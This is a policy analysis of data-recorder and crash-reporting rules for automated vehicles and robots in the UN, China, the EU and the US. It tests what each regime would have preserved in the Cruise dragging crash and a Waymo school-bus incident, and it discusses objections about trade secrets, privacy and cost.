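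Both texts require a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). According to a guidance document that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the recorder stores a time-stamped entry when the driving system switches on or off, leaves the conditions it was designed for, or falls back to a safer state. At a trigger such as a collision, it also saves continuous data on the vehicle's motion and sensors. The drafters had left the rule for camera images blank. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a correction in April 2026 made images mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. The working group also agreed on a definition of "detected objects", so the data may partly show how the driving system interpreted its surroundings.

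According to Sidley's summary of the draft, the recorder must also resist tampering and deliver its data in standard formats through an electronic interface, and manufacturers must supply the information needed to interpret the data. Under these requirements, the plaintiffs in the Tesla case would not have needed to look for a hacker, provided they had a right to the data. Regulation No. 157, an earlier UN rule for automated lane keeping, leaves access to the data up to national law and lets a full recorder overwrite its oldest data. The new texts probably work the same way. The drafters are still writing guidance on what "readily accessible" means, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest date for adopting it.

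GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group behind the recorder saw its main purposes as monitoring safety and showing when the automated system was in control. Others may use the data to settle liability, but that was not the goal. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025), which gives technical advice to the UK government, does include incident investigation among the uses of the data.

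Manufacturers also have to monitor their vehicles in service, investigate safety-relevant occurrences and report them to the authorities. This duty could cover dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash, but such behaviour may not trigger the recorder. The working group has postponed near misses to a second phase of its work and has not yet agreed on what counts as one.

The UN regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, so it does not require a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) in delivery robots on the pavement or mobile robots in a warehouse.

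### China's recorder standard

China's mandatory national standard GB 44497-2024 has required a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) in newly approved types of automated cars, buses and lorries since 1 January 2026. Models approved earlier have about a year longer to comply. The recorder stores time-stamped events, such as the automated driving system switching on or asking a person to take over, and a series of readings around a collision.

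China is also preparing a wider safety rule for automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the rule builds on the draft global regulation and adds more detailed provisions. A manufacturer that sells in both China and Europe may therefore be able to use much of the same recorder, but will probably have to meet two sets of detailed requirements.

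### European logs and access rights

In the EU, the duty to record depends on the type of machine. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the conditions for approving driverless cars, requires them to record events including requests sent to a remote operator and the operator's inputs.

Robot arms and mobile robots fall under the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027. A machine must log interventions in its safety software and each version uploaded after the sale, and this log must remain available for five years after the upload. An investigator could then tell which version was running at the time of an accident. The draft ethical black box standard doesn't guarantee this. Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" and some autonomy must also record data on how their software-based safety systems make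 decisions, and keep it for a year.

Of the binding rules discussed here, this one comes closest to requiring reasons, but it applies only to safety functions, such as stopping for a person, so it would not normally cover a gripper that drops a steel part. A manufacturer could also argue that a neural network whose weights no longer change after the sale is not self-evolving. The logs serve only to prove to a national authority, on its reasoned request, that the machine complies with the regulation, and an injured worker gets no right to read them.

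The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their life. The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The instructions must explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs. Such instructions would have helped the investigators in Bristol who struggled with the exoskeleton's data. The provider must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause.

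These duties do not yet apply. They were originally due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amendment now in force, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Road vehicles fall mostly outside the Act, and the deal behind the amendment left machinery mainly to the Machinery Regulation. Among the robots discussed here, the logging duty therefore matters most for surgical robots that use AI, though injuries involving them are still reported under the existing rules for medical devices.

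The Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives the user of a connected product a right to the data that the manufacturer can readily obtain. It doesn't require a robot to record anything. The manufacturer must provide the data free of charge, in the same quality as the manufacturer has, along with the information needed to interpret them. The user may also have the data sent to someone else. Before a sale, the seller must describe what data the product generates and how long they will be stored.

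This is probably the most useful of the European rules for everyday faults. A factory whose gripper keeps dropping parts could ask for the stored motor currents and finger positions and have an independent engineer examine them. But the right covers raw and lightly processed data, not conclusions that software derives from them, so a robot's plans may fall outside it. The right belongs to whoever owns, rents or leases the product. For a robotaxi that is normally the operating company, so a pedestrian has no claim to the data under this rule.

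### Recorders and crash reports in the United States

US federal rules require neither a DSSAD nor an event data recorder. They only set minimum requirements for event data recorders that manufacturers choose to fit. These recorders save data such as speed, braking and seat belt use when an airbag fires, or when the car's speed changes by at least 5 mph within 150 milliseconds. A recorder may later overwrite the data unless an airbag fired. In December 2024 NHTSA increased the required pre-crash recording from 5 seconds at two readings a second to 20 seconds at ten readings a second. It gave most manufacturers until September 2027 to comply.

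The data belong to the car's owner or lessee. Other people generally need consent or a court order to access them, with exceptions that include federal safety investigations. Manufacturers must ensure that a tool for reading the data is commercially available. These requirements would not have given the plaintiffs in the Benavides case the Autopilot snapshot, because the rule covers the crash recorder's standard data, not a file of camera and planning data.

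For automated cars, NHTSA relies more on a June 2021 order that requires companies to report any crash in which the automated system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies originally had one day to report a serious crash and ten to update the report. Since June 2025 they have had five days. Companies must submit a form and a written description, but the order doesn't require them to record anything in the car. NHTSA also needs federal approval to keep collecting these reports. *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* announces the agency's request to reinstate that approval, with changes.

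The order lets companies claim confidentiality for the software version, the written description, and whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for. Tesla claimed it for the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes, so NHTSA could read them but the public could not until May 2026. Outsiders then learned from the reports what the remote operators had been doing in the first two crashes under remote control. People trying to judge whether remote driving was safe had waited ten months for the first of these accounts.

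California also requires a driverless car to save its sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, in a form that nobody can alter. The company must preserve the data for three years.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | What it requires a record of | Trigger | How long | Who may read it | Reasons or events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN texts (DSSAD) | Changes in system status, motion, sensor data, images | A status change or a collision | Probably until newer data replace it | Depends on national law | Events, perhaps with detected objects |
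| China, GB 44497-2024 | Changes in system status, readings around a collision | A status change or a collision | Probably until newer data replace it | Depends on Chinese law | Events |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Safety software versions and interventions | An upload or intervention | 5 years | National authorities, on request | Events |
| EU Machinery Regulation, self-evolving machines | Decisions by safety software | Normal operation | 1 year | National authorities, on request | Decisions, possibly with reasons |
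| EU AI Act | Events that help to identify risks | Normal operation | At least 6 months | Provider, organisation using the system, authorities | Events |
| EU Data Act | Nothing new | A request from the user | No minimum | The user and anyone the user chooses | Raw data |
| US recorder rule | Speed, braking, seat belts and similar data, if the car has a recorder | An airbag or a sudden change in speed | Protected only if an airbag fired | Owner or lessee, others with permission | Events |
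| US crash-reporting order | A written report | A crash | No duty to keep car data | NHTSA, and the public except for confidential parts | What the company writes |
| California | Sensor data from 30 seconds before impact | A collision | 3 years | Not specified | Sensor data |

Only the second row on the Machinery Regulation mentions decision-making. None of the vehicle rules require an automated car to store the reasons for what it did.

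### What the rules would have preserved of the Cruise crash

The US recorder rule would probably have preserved nothing. If the car weighed 1,700 kg and the pedestrian 70 kg, hitting her at 18.6 mph would have slowed the car by about 0.7 mph, and hard braking would have slowed it by another 2.7 mph in 150 milliseconds. The total of 3.4 mph is below the rule's 5 mph threshold. California's rule would have preserved the approach to the collision, including the moments when the car tracked her across its lane, but not what followed.

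A DSSAD would have done better. The car registered a collision, although it misjudged where the impact was, so the recorder should have been triggered. Images up to 7 seconds after the impact would have covered about 5 of the 7 seconds in which the car moved again (from 1.83 to 8.8 seconds after the impact), but not the final stop. They would have shown the dragging only if they came from a suitable camera, since the woman's legs were visible on the left side. The recorder should also have logged the fallback manoeuvre, with a timestamp proving that the car set off before remote staff could have influenced it.

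It would probably not have shown why the car pulled over. An IEEE 7001 log at level 4 would have had to include a reason, such as "side impact, so pull over". An investigator could then have compared the stated side impact with the camera images and found the mistake.

But Cruise had all these data within hours, and the difficulty was getting the company to hand them over. The crash-reporting order mattered more in this case than any recorder. It required Cruise to submit a written account, which later became the basis of a penalty and a criminal charge, but it did not require Cruise to attach the video.

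The current five-day deadline might have helped, because *Forbes* had reported the dragging by the fourth day. A company filing on the fifth day would have found it much harder to leave the dragging out.

None of these rules would have given the pedestrian a right to much. In the EU, she could have asked for the pictures of herself under data protection law, but she would have needed a lawsuit or an authority's help to get the rest.

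### What they would have preserved of the school bus incident

The Waymo in Austin hit nothing, so it would not have triggered a crash recorder, California's rule or the federal reporting order. A DSSAD might not have stored anything useful either, because the automated system stayed on and passing a school bus doesn't in itself count as a fallback or an exit from the conditions the car was designed for.

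Under the EU's rules for driverless cars, the car's log should contain one entry for its question and another for the agent's reply, so an investigator would know that a person had intervened before the car moved. This would distinguish the case from the earlier ones in which the software set off by mistake. But the rules don't clearly require the car to store the wording of the question, and a time-stamped entry reading "input received" would not show that the agent had answered "No".

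Under the UN texts, the manufacturer would probably have had to report the incident to the authority as a safety-relevant occurrence, even though nobody was hurt. That is an improvement on rules that require a report only after a crash. But the authority would still depend on the manufacturer to notice the violation, and nothing would prompt the car to flag its actions once it had accepted an agent's answer that there was no active school bus.

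None of the rules clearly requires a company to keep a record of what the agent saw, which is the evidence most likely to explain the wrong answer. A rule could require companies to store the question, the answer and a recording of the agent's screen for every remote session. At 5 megabits a second, 30 seconds of screen video takes about 19 megabytes. Seventy agents serving a fleet of 3,000 cars would produce less than 160 gigabytes an hour, even if they worked without a pause. May Mobility already records its agents' screens, so the idea is practical.

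### Objections and replies

Companies worry that recorders and reports will expose trade secrets. SAFE, a US energy-security group, told NHTSA that standard data access and reporting could enable reverse engineering, surveillance and forced disclosure to foreign governments. It wants rules to require only a "minimal viable dataset". The concern is reasonable for detailed sensor data, because a competitor with records from hundreds of crashes could learn a good deal about what a rival's software detects and how soon.

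The case for confidentiality is much weaker for descriptions of what happened. The Tesla descriptions released in May 2026 concern a fence, a barricade and what the operator was trying to do, most of which a bystander could have seen. A regulator could publish such facts and let investigators read the sensor data under a duty of confidentiality. The Data Act takes a similar approach for users. A manufacturer can insist on measures to protect its secrets, but it may refuse access only in exceptional cases, when serious economic damage is highly likely. How well this works would depend on how often manufacturers claim that exception after an accident.

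To protect privacy, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), which covers ordinary event data recorders, excludes the location, the date and time, and information about the driver from the recorded data. This makes the data less useful for tracking people, but an investigator needs other evidence to link a recording to a particular crash. The DSSAD's images are more intrusive because they show bystanders, but they cover only 14 seconds around a collision, far less than the continuous video that many robotaxis already record. Limiting who may see the images would protect bystanders better than removing them, because without the images an investigator may be unable to tell whether someone was under the car.

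When the UN working group discussed the next version of the ordinary recorder, industry opposed raising the rate from two readings a second to ten because of the work involved. Regulators wanted the higher rate to reconstruct accidents, and they got it. Memory can't be the main expense, because a hundred 4-byte values stored ten times a second for 20 seconds take up only 80 kilobytes. Redesigning and retesting the recorder costs more, especially if it has to finish writing after a crash has cut the power. Manufacturers pay those costs once per model, but the burden would be greater for a small robot maker than for a car company.

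The best-supported objection is that companies can comply on paper. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the UN forum that the new texts rely more on safety management, the manufacturer's own safety argument and reporting than on strict tests with a pass mark. The FIA welcomes the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but calls them the beginning of a framework, not final proof that the technology is safe. Cruise filed its first two federal reports promptly but left the dragging out of both.

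The UN texts require audits, and supporters can argue that a fixed test would be too inflexible for technology that changes every few months. But an audit of procedures would not necessarily have caught Cruise's omission, which came to light when the report was compared with the video. Regulators could make that comparison routine by requiring the full recording with every report of a serious crash.

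They could also test the records before a robot goes into service. The manufacturer would stage a failure with a dummy, and an outside team would get only the data the law guarantees. If the team couldn't work out what had happened, the manufacturer would have to improve the records before approval.
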